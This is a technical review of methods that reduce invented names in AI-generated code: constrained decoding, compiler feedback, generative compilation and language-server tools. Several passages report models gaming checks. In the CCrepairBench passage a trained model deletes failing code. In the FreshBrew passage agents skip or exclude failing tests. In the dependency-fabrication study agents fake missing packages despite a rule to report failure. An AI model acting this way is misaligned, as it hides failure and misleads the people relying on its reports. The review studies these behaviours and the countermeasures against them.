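CodeLlama 34B continued `parseInt(num` with `, 10)`, which does not compile because `parseInt` requires text and `num` is a number. The checker has to block this continuation, but it can't reject `num` itself, because `num.toString()` would be text. At each step, it has to determine whether any continuation could still give the right type.

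To answer it, the checker searches through types, starting from the number it has and considering each operation that TypeScript allows on it. Accessing `toString` gives a function, and calling that function gives text, which is the type it needs, so the checker allows `.toString`. The search could continue forever, since functions have members that return further functions, so the checker skips types that look too complicated. It stays sound, because every beginning it accepts has some valid completion, but it is incomplete, because it may reject a valid program that depends on a skipped type.

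Running this search for every token in the vocabulary was so slow that every task in the experiments timed out after five minutes. Instead, the software checks only the token the model picks, and has the model pick again if that token fails. With the smallest model, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. Writing a program still took about 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems.

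Compile errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP when the models wrote programs from a description. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. When models had to repair programs that did not compile, the average relative gain was 37%.

The remaining compile errors came from programs that the model never finished. The checker guarantees that a valid completion exists, but the model may never write it. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number. The model wrote `toString` instead and then kept chaining text operations until it reached the limit.

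### When the checker rejects valid programs

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same checker with the same six models and got the opposite result. They ran each model ten times on HumanEval, with and without the constraint, at three temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. The table shows the averages at the lowest temperature, 0.1.

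| Model | Pass the tests, constrained | Pass the tests, unconstrained | Compile, constrained | Compile, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0% | 35.7% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 58.4% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 82.3% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5% | 50.3% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

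All six models passed more tests without the constraint, and four of them also produced more programs that compiled. The constraint lowered Qwen2.5 32B's pass rate by 10 points. Even a perfect constraint could have raised it by at most 1.9 points, because only 1.9% of the model's unconstrained programs failed to compile.

The checker supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it does not allow forward references, where a program calls a function that it defines further down, although TypeScript programmers often use them. Biagiola and colleagues ran the checker on the programs that Gemma 2 2B had written for HumanEval without constraints and that the ordinary compiler accepted. It rejected 982 of these 4,231 programs, or 23%.

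One of the tasks was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the constraint, the model called `isPalindrome(i)` in the main function and defined `isPalindrome` below it, which is valid. With the constraint, the model could not write that call because `isPalindrome` was not yet defined. It had already written `is`, so the checker steered it to `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The model then put the palindrome logic in a helper called `isN`, which the program never called. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer.

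Here the constraint replaced a correct name, `isPalindrome`, with `isNaN`, which existed but was wrong. `isPalindrome` was not a hallucination, because it would have existed by the end of the program. In other cases, the same switch to `isNaN` made the model repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

Biagiola and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to its finished programs, to check whether the constraint was pushing models toward text they would not normally write. At the lowest temperature, constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22% of tasks, and those that ran out of time were the least probable. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference disappeared on tasks it solved both with and without the constraint. So the checker does little harm when the model's usual solution stays within the supported part of the language.

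### Changing the model or completing the rules

One remedy is to train the model to write programs that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the constrained pass rate rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, while the unconstrained rate stayed at about 82%.

For Gemma 2 2B the gap nearly closed, mostly because the unconstrained pass rate fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The constrained rate barely moved, from 32.0% to 32.1%. The reward did not depend on whether a program solved its task, so the training could favor incorrect programs that suited the checker. The training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test problems, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

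The other remedy is to make the rules complete. This is hard for TypeScript but easy for TOML, a simple language for configuration files. Biagiola and colleagues had three models write 100 TOML documents, first without rules, then with TOML's complete syntax, and then with versions of that syntax that each left out one feature. The table shows how often the documents matched the reference exactly.

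| Rules | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete syntax | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys, such as `a.b = 1` | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

Complete rules helped the smallest model a lot but didn't help the largest, because it made almost no syntax errors. The last row is more surprising. Banning the space before an equals sign took the newest and largest model from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time, even though `port = 80` and `port= 80` mean the same thing. A model can easily leave out comments, but if it normally puts a space before every equals sign, this ban forces it to make an unusual choice on almost every line.

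These experiments concern syntax, so they are only indirect evidence about invented names. They show that an incomplete rule does more damage the more often the model would have used what the rule forbids. A missing entry in a list of methods may do no harm if the model would rarely use that method, but a checker that rejects forward references will interfere all the time.

### Why the two TypeScript studies disagree

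Both studies used the same checker, models and limits of 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens, and their unconstrained results were close. At a temperature of 1, Qwen2.5 32B passed 79.6% of HumanEval in the study by Mündler and colleagues and 81.5% in the study by Biagiola and colleagues. With the constraint, it passed 81.8% in the first study and 74.7% in the second.

The two groups differed mainly in when they applied the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely, then generated a new program with the constraint only if the first one failed to compile. They did this to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript, since theirs did not.

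Under this procedure, the constraint could not lower the pass rate. A program that passes its tests must compile, so every such program stayed in the results. The constraint affected only programs that had already failed. The forward reference to `isPalindrome`, for instance, would have compiled on the first attempt, so the checker would not have run on it. The procedure also gave failed programs another attempt. Some of these might have passed on an unconstrained retry, but the study did not include one for comparison.

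The reported halving of compile errors is therefore good evidence for using the constraint as a fallback when an ordinary compiler rejects a program. It does not show that constraining every program helps, and the results of Biagiola and colleagues suggest that doing so usually hurts when the checker is this incomplete.

Monitor-guided decoding may be less prone to this problem, because it intervenes only at certain points and uses a mature language server. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that such servers rely on heuristics when code is unfinished, and can suggest wrong names or omit correct ones. The researchers ran no tests, so it is unclear how often this led to a wrong program.

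### Access to the model's probabilities

Like the docstring grammar, all of these methods need control over how the model picks its tokens. Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that commercial services returned only the chosen tokens, not the full list of probabilities, so customers could not apply such a checker themselves. Providers can apply one, and some already used constrained decoding to guarantee that output followed a given data format. Agrawal and colleagues, however, applied their monitor to text-davinci-003 through a commercial service, and their software includes an approximate version for services that let users block a limited number of tokens.

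The time these methods add varies a lot. An unoptimized version of monitor-guided decoding raised the average time to complete a method from 23 to 41 seconds with CodeGen 6B, another open code model. MARIN added only about 0.02 seconds, but it completes a single call, so it can prepare the list of valid names in advance.

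## Returning compiler errors to the model

A compiler's error messages can help any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial models that don't let customers control token choice. Usually, the model writes a whole file and other software compiles it. If the compiler rejects the file, the software adds the error messages to the prompt, and the model either edits its code or writes the file again. This loop repeats until the code compiles or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

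When a model invents a name, the compiler's error message is usually precise. Suppose a model writing Rust adds a price to a list with `prices.push_item(4)`. Rust's lists have a `push` method but no `push_item`. The Rust compiler needs a definition for every name, so it rejects the program and reports the line, the missing method and the type of `prices`. Mypy and Pyright, by contrast, often reported no errors in broken Python programs.

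The loop works less well when there are many messages. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), models with a compiler and five attempts could fix straightforward errors such as undeclared references, but struggled with messages that contained several errors. (The models without a compiler had only one attempt, so the study can't separate the value of the messages from the value of trying again.)

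### Why one mistake produces many messages

A model translating a C library into Rust might assume that a record called `Packet` has a field named `length`, when the real field is `len`. Once `length` is in the text, the model is likely to write it again, because it predicts each token from what came before. If it uses the wrong name in twelve places, the compiler reports twelve errors. Lines that depend on the mistake less directly can fail too, for instance if they convert values to suit a type that the real field does not have. The model then receives all these errors at once, although they come from one wrong assumption.

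*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) found that when the compiler checked finished Rust files written by models, its reports contained 13.8 distinct diagnostics on average. Some reports on code translated from C contained several hundred. The model had also spent time writing code after its first mistake, and then had to change much of it.

### Checking a program before it is finished

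Reporting the first mistake while the model is still writing would help, but an ordinary compiler can't check unfinished code. Mündler and colleagues wrote a separate checker for part of TypeScript. Writing one for Rust would be a huge task, because the part of the Rust compiler that checks programs has more than 600,000 lines of code.

Generative compilation, developed by some of the same researchers, turns the unfinished program into a complete one and passes it to the existing compiler. The software that does this is about 5,000 lines long, and the compiler needed only a small patch to expose the types it infers.

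The paper's example is a function that removes a header from a message. These are its first three lines, with comments added:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];       // tag refers to the start of msg
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);            // this deletes the start of msg
let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");  // but tag is still in use here
```

At any one time, Rust allows either any number of read-only references to a value or a single reference that can change it. Here `tag` is a read-only reference to part of `msg`, and the program still uses it after `drain` has changed `msg`. The ordinary loop would detect this conflict only after the model had finished the function, but generative compilation detects it sooner.

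1. The model has written as far as `let prio = tag.`, including the dot. Without the dot, the line could still have become valid, because `tag` might have been the start of a longer name. With it, no continuation can work.
2. The software replaces the unfinished line with `&tag;`, which keeps the use of `tag` and drops the rest. It adds `hole_val()`, a placeholder that fits any type, as the function's result, and then closes the function with a bracket.
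3. The Rust compiler checks this complete program and reports the conflict between `tag` and `drain`.
4. The software matches the locations in the report to the model's own text, so the model never sees the placeholder.
5. The model receives its unfinished code and the message, and starts the file again. This time it writes `let tag = msg[..HEADER_SIZE].to_string();`, which makes a separate copy of the header, so deleting the original does no harm.

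The model keeps writing while the compiler checks its code. When a check finishes, the software starts another on the newest text. Once the file is complete, the compiler checks it without placeholders.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Constrained decoding can't take back a token. If its checker accepts a beginning that has no valid ending, the model can't finish a valid program, so the checker has to be sound. Generative compilation can tolerate a missed error, because a later check or the final compilation will catch it. A false alarm is worse, since the model would throw away good code and try to fix a fault that isn't there, so generative compilation needs a complete checker.

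Generative compilation would accept the early call to `isPalindrome` that the TypeScript checker blocked, because it suppresses any error that later code could still resolve.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved that their method is complete for Featherweight Rust, a small mathematical model of Rust, and sound at the end of each statement. For full Rust, they argue this informally, one construct at a time. The proofs cover only whether the checker accepts a program, not whether its error message describes the real mistake.

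### What earlier feedback changed

The experiment compared a single attempt without feedback, the ordinary loop on finished code, and generative compilation followed, where necessary, by the ordinary loop. Seven models translated 20 C libraries into Rust and wrote 30 small programs that needed a recently changed function from a popular Rust library. The researchers chose the C libraries from a set of 100 because they were the hardest for GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8. These tasks are harder than everyday programming, and newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the error rates are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging current models.

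Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of outputs did not compile across the 14 combinations of model and task. The average was 20.7% with feedback on finished code and 13.1% with feedback during writing. The table shows the share of outputs that did not compile and the share that passed the tests, for the average and for some individual combinations. Each cell lists the figures for the three conditions in the order above.

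| Model and task | Did not compile | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 65.9 / 20.7 / 13.1% | 26.4 / 59.5 / 63.0% |
| Opus 4.8, changed interfaces | 51.7 / 6.7 / 0.0% | 43.3 / 85.0 / 86.7% |
| GLM 5.2, changed interfaces | 80.0 / 45.0 / 16.7% | 20.0 / 53.3 / 71.7% |
| Kimi K2.7, translation | 65.8 / 38.6 / 11.0% | 23.7 / 39.9 / 53.9% |
| GLM 5.2, translation | 60.5 / 17.1 / 15.4% | 25.4 / 51.3 / 50.4% |
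| Qwen 397B, translation | 64.5 / 13.2 / 12.7% | 23.2 / 54.8 / 53.1% |
| Qwen 9B, changed interfaces | 90.0 / 43.3 / 43.3% | 10.0 / 48.3 / 41.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary loop, though some of it may be due to extra attempts, since a model without feedback had one try and a model in the loop had up to 15 or 20 further rounds. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is fairer because both had the same total budget. Feedback during writing lowered the compile error rate in 13 of the 14 combinations, significantly so in nine (in the statistical sense).

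The last three rows are the cases where fewer programs passed the tests than with the ordinary loop. The drops for GLM 5.2 and Qwen 397B are under two points. Qwen 9B's drop is larger, though still not statistically significant. Its compile error rate also did not improve. This small model often wrote the same faulty beginning again after a restart, and it needed more than ten restarts in 40.9% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for GPT 5.3 Codex. After ten restarts, the software let a model finish its file, with five rounds of ordinary feedback left on the changed-interface tasks. The ordinary loop had 15, which may explain why Qwen 9B did better with it.

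Generative compilation returns errors before the file is finished, but it initially repaired fewer programs per round than the ordinary loop, because a report on a finished file covers every error the compiler can find. From the fourth restart, generative compilation repaired more.

Generative compilation also added less time to each task than the ordinary loop, an average of 135 seconds instead of 233, despite the extra checks. Its error reports were shorter too, with 5.5 diagnostics on average instead of 13.8.

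### Why invented names come to light late

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also took 961 faulty files that models had written without feedback and fed them to the checker at the speed of a typical model. In the median case, the checker reported an error 3 lines after the location given by the ordinary compiler. A check at the end of the file would have come 89 lines after that location.

The result is much less encouraging for fabricated names. In the slowest quarter of detections, the delay was at least 25 lines and averaged 99. In 90.5% of these slow detections, the compiler could not find a name or import (63.8%) or a method or function (26.7%).

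To avoid false alarms, the checker has to wait before reporting a missing function or method, often until the end of the file. If a model calls `format_tag(msg)` on line 10 and no such function exists, it may still define one on line 200. Rust programs can also add methods to an existing type further down the file, so even `prices.push_item(4)` could turn out to be valid. By the time the checker reports an error, the model may have used the invented function many times, as it would have in the ordinary loop.

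The 90.5% is a share of the slow detections, not of all missing names, and some of those names will be real ones that the model did not import. Still, it suggests that generative compilation is weakest on the errors most relevant to hallucination.

Invented fields are an exception. The definition of a Rust record lists all of its fields, and later code cannot add one. If the model writes `packet.length` for a field that does not exist, the checker can report the error once the following text shows that this is not a method call. If the model writes `packet.length()`, the checker may have to wait, because later code could define the method. On the changed-interface tasks, nonexistent fields accounted for 12.6% of the errors that caused a restart in the middle of a file, and calls with the wrong number of arguments accounted for 18.1%. Monitor-guided decoding, which uses a language server's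 list of valid names, could block the invented method at once, but it would also block a method that the model was about to define.

### Programs that compile and still fail

A program that compiles can still fail its tests. On tasks with changed interfaces, feedback during writing eliminated Opus 4.8's compile errors, which had affected 4 of its 60 programs, but only one more program passed the tests. The same pattern appears across all seven models. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, since each model wrote 60 programs for these tasks.

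| Feedback | Compiled, out of 420 | Passed the tests | Compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 119 | 9 (7% of those that compiled) |
| On finished code | 324 | 291 | 33 (10%) |
| During writing | 363 | 309 | 54 (15%) |

Feedback during writing produced 39 more programs that compiled than the ordinary loop did, but only 18 more that passed the tests. This gap is partly expected, since the programs that take longest to compile probably belong to the hardest tasks. Some repairs may also have satisfied the compiler without solving the task, but the counts can't separate the two explanations. With only about three tests per task, some of the programs that passed may also be wrong.

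*HELIOS* (2026) found a similar gap in decompilation, reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Compiler feedback raised the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs that compiled from 85.2% to 94.9%, but functional correctness rose only from 49.2% to 53.2%. According to the paper, correctness improved because fixing a missing declaration or a mismatched type often makes the model reconsider the surrounding logic. Feedback can therefore lead the model to fix errors the compiler didn't report, though it often doesn't.

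A model can silence an error without fixing the program. To get rid of the message about `prices.push_item(4)`, it could delete the line, define a `push_item` method that does nothing, or write `prices.insert(0, 4)`, which uses a real method but puts the price at the wrong end of the list. The compiler would accept any of these, and the loop would end.

### Deleting the code that fails

In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, to repair C++ programs, and rewarded it only when the result compiled. The model learned to make 97.0% of the programs compile, but only 0.9% of its repairs were genuine. In 96% of its successes, it had deleted the offending code.

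They then changed the reward so that the model received nothing unless a larger language model judged the repair genuine. With this reward, 81.9% of the programs compiled and 70.8% of the repairs were genuine, up from 63.9% and 49.9% before any training. The judge is only a rough guide, however. On a sample of 100 repairs, its agreement with human experts scored 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.59).

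A model without this training can also produce repairs that compile but are not genuine. Qwen2.5 72B, without the training, got 88.4% of the programs to compile, while the judge accepted 78.7% of its repairs. The difference includes both deletions and excessive changes, so it is not a deletion rate.

Tests catch many such repairs, unless the model removes the tests too. In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) had agents move 228 projects from Java 8 to Java 17. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.8% of the projects compiled and 63.2% passed their tests. The researchers also counted a migration as a failure if the share of the project's code that its tests ran had dropped by more than five percentage points, which lowered the success rate to 52.3%. About one in six of the projects that passed their tests failed this check.

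In one project, the agent changed the build settings to exclude the two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 edited a test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java. After o3-mini migrated a project, the code compiled and passed its tests even though the program could no longer find one of its main business components. The program caught and logged the error, and the agent took the passing tests as success.

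May and colleagues chose the five-point limit after reviewing 50 migrations by hand. Every larger drop came from an agent gaming the check, but many smaller drops did too, so the 52.3% may still include some false successes.

### Substituting another name

A wrong but existing identifier is harder to count than a deletion, because the program still looks complete. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the hallucinations in model-written repairs and lists incorrect use of an interface as a separate category. It also describes repairs that pass all the developers' tests by adding a narrow rule for the failing case. A wrong identifier could also pass the tests if none of them depends on the difference between it and the correct one.

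The 54 programs that compiled but failed in the changed-interface experiment would include any substitutions that the tests caught, along with other logical errors. Measuring substitution separately would require comparing the name in each rejected program with the name in its repair and judging whether the new one does what the task needs.

Library updates make this kind of mistake more likely, because a removed method often has several plausible replacements. *Byam* (2025) describes a tool that gives a model the compiler's errors and a list of what changed in the library's interface, so the model does not have to guess. The tool then rebuilds the project and runs its tests. If the code compiles but a test fails, the tool records this as a different kind of failure rather than a successful repair.

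Some library updates change what a method does but keep its name. The code still compiles, so a repair loop triggered by compiler errors never starts. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) presents a tool for these cases that runs the failing test under the old and new versions of the library and starts the repair from the difference in behavior.

### Defining the missing name

Defining a missing function is often the right repair. If a program calls `isPalindrome` without defining it, for example, the model can write the function. But it is a problem if the name is supposed to refer to something outside the program, such as a library, and the model writes an imitation.

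*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested this with agents that install a Python project's packages and run its tests. Each test project depended on a made-up package that, according to its documentation, came from a source the agent could not reach, such as a private company server. The agent could make the tests pass only by writing a fake package or changing the tests. The feedback came from failed installations and tests rather than a compiler, but the agent was in much the same position as a model whose code imports a nonexistent package.

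An agent called SetupX, using Qwen3.5-Plus, got the tests to pass in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule to the prompt prohibiting replacements and requiring the agent to report that the setup was impossible. The agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one of them, the model quoted the rule and concluded that it should report failure, but in the same reply it described a fake package as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires", then wrote one.

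The ordinary compiler loop has a similar weakness, because it ends only when the code compiles or the rounds run out. Matter built a simpler agent to see whether another way to stop would help, and ran it 16 times with Qwen3.5-Plus and 16 times with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change to the agent | Fake packages, Qwen3.5-Plus | Fake packages, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
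| A direct ban on replacements in the prompt | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The ban, the tool, and an end to the run after a report | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only change. With the ban alone, Qwen3.5-Plus faked packages in only 3 runs, and the other 13 continued to the 60-step limit. With the full combination, 15 of 16 runs ended with a report that the setup was impossible. The samples are small, and the difference between 3 and 0 runs with faked packages is not statistically significant.

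The same combination needed adjustment for some agents. In SetupX, it stopped the fake packages completely only after Matter turned all of the agent's actions, including the report, into proper tool calls. In Repo2Run, another setup agent, 13 of 16 runs still passed the tests after that change. None did after Matter also removed a reminder to pass the tests, which had followed every step, and replaced the agent's prompt with one that emphasized passing them less.

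## Letting a coding agent query the project through a language server

A compiler loop catches a wrong name only after the model has used it. A coding agent, a model that works on a project by making tool calls in a loop, can look the name up first if it has access to a language server. Monitor-guided decoding used the same kind of server to block tokens, but here the agent chooses its own queries and can ignore the results.

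### What the agent asks and what comes back

Suppose an agent needs to understand the function `apply_discount` in a small shop program before changing it. Line 12 of `checkout.py`, `total = apply_discount(subtotal, 10)`, calls the function. The agent can send four requests in the Language Server Protocol (LSP), the standard message format for language servers.

| The agent asks for | Name of the request | Reply, shortened |
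|---|---|---|
| The definition | `textDocument/definition` | `pricing.py`, line 41 |
| The type signature | `textDocument/hover` | `apply_discount(price: float, percent: float) -> float` |
| All references | `textDocument/references` | `checkout.py`, line 12; `invoice.py`, line 30 |
| Current diagnostics | `textDocument/diagnostic` | `"discount_rate" is not a known attribute of module "pricing"` |

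This is the request for the definition, slightly shortened, followed by the reply:

```json
{"id": 7, "method": "textDocument/definition",
 "params": {"textDocument": {"uri": "file:///shop/checkout.py"},
            "position": {"line": 11, "character": 8}}}

{"id": 7, "result": [{"uri": "file:///shop/pricing.py",
                      "range": {"start": {"line": 40, "character": 4},
                                "end": {"line": 40, "character": 18}}}]}
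```

Line numbers in the protocol start at zero, so 11 means line 12. The reply contains a location but no code, so the agent still has to open `pricing.py` to read the function.

The first three requests also need a position in a file. If the agent only suspects that the project has a function called `discount_price`, it has no position to give and must use another request that searches the whole project for a name. Because positions are awkward for a model, most agents use a wrapper. Yifan Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) describes one called Lanser-CLI, which accepts addresses such as `py://pkg.mod#Class.method:sig`, meaning the signature of that method, and converts them to positions.

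### What an empty reply means

If the agent searches for `discount_price` and gets no results, the name may be fabricated, or the server may have missed a name that exists, which can happen for several reasons.

A language server may return incomplete results because it has not yet read the whole project. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked the language server Pyright for all references to a function in requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Pyright returned one result, the function's definition. Waiting 40 seconds made no difference, but once every source file was open, Pyright returned 14 results. Another server, pylsp, found only 5 of 15 references. An incomplete reply is more dangerous than an empty one because the agent has no reason to doubt it.

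The server may also read the wrong version of a library. If the project runs in one Python environment and the server reads another, a recently added function seems to be missing, and a removed one seems to be available. Separate search tools can have the same problem. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an agent with two such tools for Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. One searches the newest version of Lean's mathematics library and the other searches an older version, so one may find a theorem that the other doesn't. Lanser-CLI records the Python version, the environment's path and the server's version with each reply, which makes a mismatch easier to spot.

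The server may also keep using the old text of a file after an agent edits it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), another Lean project, gives its agents commands to refresh the server when the diagnostics no longer match the latest edits.

Finally, a Python program can create names while it runs:

```python
for name in ("red", "green"):
    setattr(palette, name, load_color(name))
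```

After this loop, `palette.red` works, but a server that only reads the code is unlikely to list it.

An empty reply from a language server shows only that the server found nothing in the files and packages it had loaded. Lanser-CLI makes the cause clearer by using different error codes for a missing target, a mismatched version of the project, a timeout and a file that changed during the request, and it marks the last three as worth retrying. With a tool without these codes, the agent can ask about a name that certainly exists, such as another function in the same file. If that reply is also empty, the problem is probably with the server.

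Even a reliable "not found" result shows only that the name doesn't exist. A prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a warning that when a name isn't found, the mathematical fact may still be in the library under another name.

### Using a wrong guess as a search query

*De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024), an early system, relies on the observation that when a model invents a name, the surrounding code often resembles what the project needs. In the paper's example, a model writing a function to find the documents most relevant to a keyword sorts them by `x.score`, which does not exist. The project has a suitable function, `relevance(document, keyword)`, but it is in a file the model has not seen.

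1. The software first lists the project's functions, classes and attributes, with their signatures. It uses a code-analysis tool called CodeQL for this, though the index behind a code editor could supply the same list.
2. The model completes the code without help and writes `x.score`.
3. The software compares each line of that guess with the list and picks up to 20 signatures with the most similar meaning, `relevance` among them.
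4. It adds these to the prompt as comments, and the model tries again. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat, up to three times in the main experiments.

Searching with the unfinished code alone found only `find_by_keyword`, which the function already used. The wrong guess was a better query.

The paper marks the new completion as correct, but the completion calls `relevance(keyword, doc)` even though the signature lists the document first. Both arguments are text, so a type checker would accept them in either order.

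Eghbali and Pradel measured how often a completion contained the exact call that the original programmer wrote. For CodeGen 2.5, the share rose from 8.3% to 13.4%, a relative gain of 61%. For UniXcoder, the smallest of the four models, it rose from 4.8% to 5.9%, or 24%. The shares are low partly because the researchers removed the tasks that a model already completed perfectly. Ordinary retrieval, which searches with the unfinished code, accounted for 3.3 points of CodeGen 2.5's 5.1-point gain. Some of the gain may also come from extra attempts, because the score used the best completion from several rounds.

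The search was the weak point. In a manual check of 20 tasks per model, it put the right signature in the prompt for only three to six of the 22–25 calls, mostly because the first guess was too different from the right code.

In a second experiment, which dealt more directly with invented names, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote tests for JavaScript projects. About 16% of the tests crashed with errors typical of calling functions that don't exist. The software retried such tests with real function signatures in the prompt. Of 622 retries, 26.8% produced a test without this kind of error, and 16.7% produced a test that passed.

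These models are all old, but the idea is still in use. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) describes a system that uses the structure of the code to retrieve a project's functions, classes and variables. The system reduced name, type and attribute errors in code by Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a very small model.

### Agents that choose their own queries

De-Hallucinator runs the same search every time, whereas newer agents decide when to look something up. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents language-server tools that jump to definitions, list references, outline a file, search the project for a name, and show which functions call which. They tested the tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, with Pyright as the server.

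| Model | Solved without the tools | Solved with them | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 97.3 | 94.4 |

The gains are ten and seven problems out of 500, and two runs of the same agent could easily differ by that much. The comparison also turns all the tools on or off together, so it can't show which of them helped.

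Song and colleagues then trained their own 32-billion-parameter model on examples of successful tool use. It solved 61.0% of the problems, compared with 61.4% before, but read 23.7% fewer tokens and took 17.5% fewer steps. They acknowledge that the additional training may account for some of the reduction.

In one example, an agent with language server tools had to fix a bug in xarray, a Python library for labeled data. The method `swap_dims` was changing the original data instead of a copy. The agent followed definitions from one function to the next until it found one that returned the original object, and it solved the problem in 57 steps. An agent in a different framework, OpenHands, searched by text, spent many steps rerunning tests and failed after 91 steps. The frameworks also differ in other ways, so the lookups may not explain the different results.

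An agent may not use the tools it is given, or may use them badly. In a pilot on 20 problems, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) offered an agent an optional tool for tracing function calls, but the agent mostly searched by text. *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) catalogs a coding assistant's mistakes, including cases where the model queried the wrong class or method and others where it retrieved the right code but ignored it.

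### Text search against a language server

Xu tested whether agents should use a language server when they can search by text instead. The usual text-search program, grep, returns every line that contains a given string. It is fast and needs no setup, but it can't distinguish a call to `stream` from a comment that mentions a stream.

Xu gave agents text search, a language server, both, or both with an instruction to use the server first. In one task, the agents had to list every place that calls a given function. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on five functions from the requests library, with three runs each. Listing a false call site lowers precision, and missing a real one lowers recall.

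| Tools | Precision | Recall | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1,136 |
| Language server | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1,347 |
| Both, free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1,354 |
| Both, server first | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1,499 |

With only the language server, the agent reported no false call sites but used 19% more tokens than with text search. The server returned only locations, so the agent had to open files to see the code, while text search returned the matching lines themselves. With both tools, the agent used even more tokens and again reported false call sites.

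The benefit depended on how common the function's name was. Xu chose six functions from Hono, a TypeScript web framework, including some whose names also appear in comments, strings and unrelated code. The last column shows the gain in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Function | Precision of text search | Gain from the language server |
|---|---|---|
| `parseAccept` | 0.07 | +0.550 |
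| `html` | 0.18 | +0.265 |
| `stream` | 0.25 | +0.428 |
| `getRuntimeKey` | 0.71 | +0.150 |
| `escapeToBuffer` | 0.84 | +0.080 |
| `decodeBase64` | 1.00 | 0 |

On this project, the language server also reduced token use by 12%, because text search returned many irrelevant lines, which the agent had to read more to sort out. In Remeda, a TypeScript library with more distinctive names, the server made no difference to accuracy.

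Another task was to find which files to change to fix a bug. The bug reports typically named the relevant function, so text search could find it directly. Opus 4.8 succeeded every time with either tool, but used 6% more tokens with the language server. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, used fewer tokens with the server (26% fewer), because it struggled to sort through the results of text search. When Opus could choose, it never used the server, and when told to use the server first, its success rate fell to 89%. On the call-site task, the three models chose the server for about half of their searches.

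The language server did worst at renaming functions that several files used. All the renames succeeded with text search, compared with 67% with the language server and 83% when the server's replies included the surrounding lines of code. One rename failed with both versions of the server because the old name, `default_hooks`, also appeared in a comment. Language servers don't treat a mention in a comment as a reference to the function, so the server left it out.

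### How far to trust these results

The study is small, with one author and five or six functions or bugs per task in each project. The libraries are popular, and the models probably saw them in training. Xu presents the size of the effects as preliminary.

The perfect precision is also partly a result of the scoring. In the Python test, the agent queried Pyright, and Xu used Pyright's list of references as the correct answer. Any location the agent copied from the server was therefore right by definition, and a real call that text search found but Pyright missed was counted as false. Xu chose Pyright as the standard because pylsp missed too many references, and warns that any server used this way has its own gaps.

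The equal recall is harder to explain, because an agent that copied a complete reply from Pyright would have scored 1.00. Xu attributes it to the agents not being thorough enough. Unfinished indexing could have had the same effect, and the paper describes preparing the index only for the renames. The list of correct answers may also have included import lines, which an agent looking for calls would reasonably leave out.

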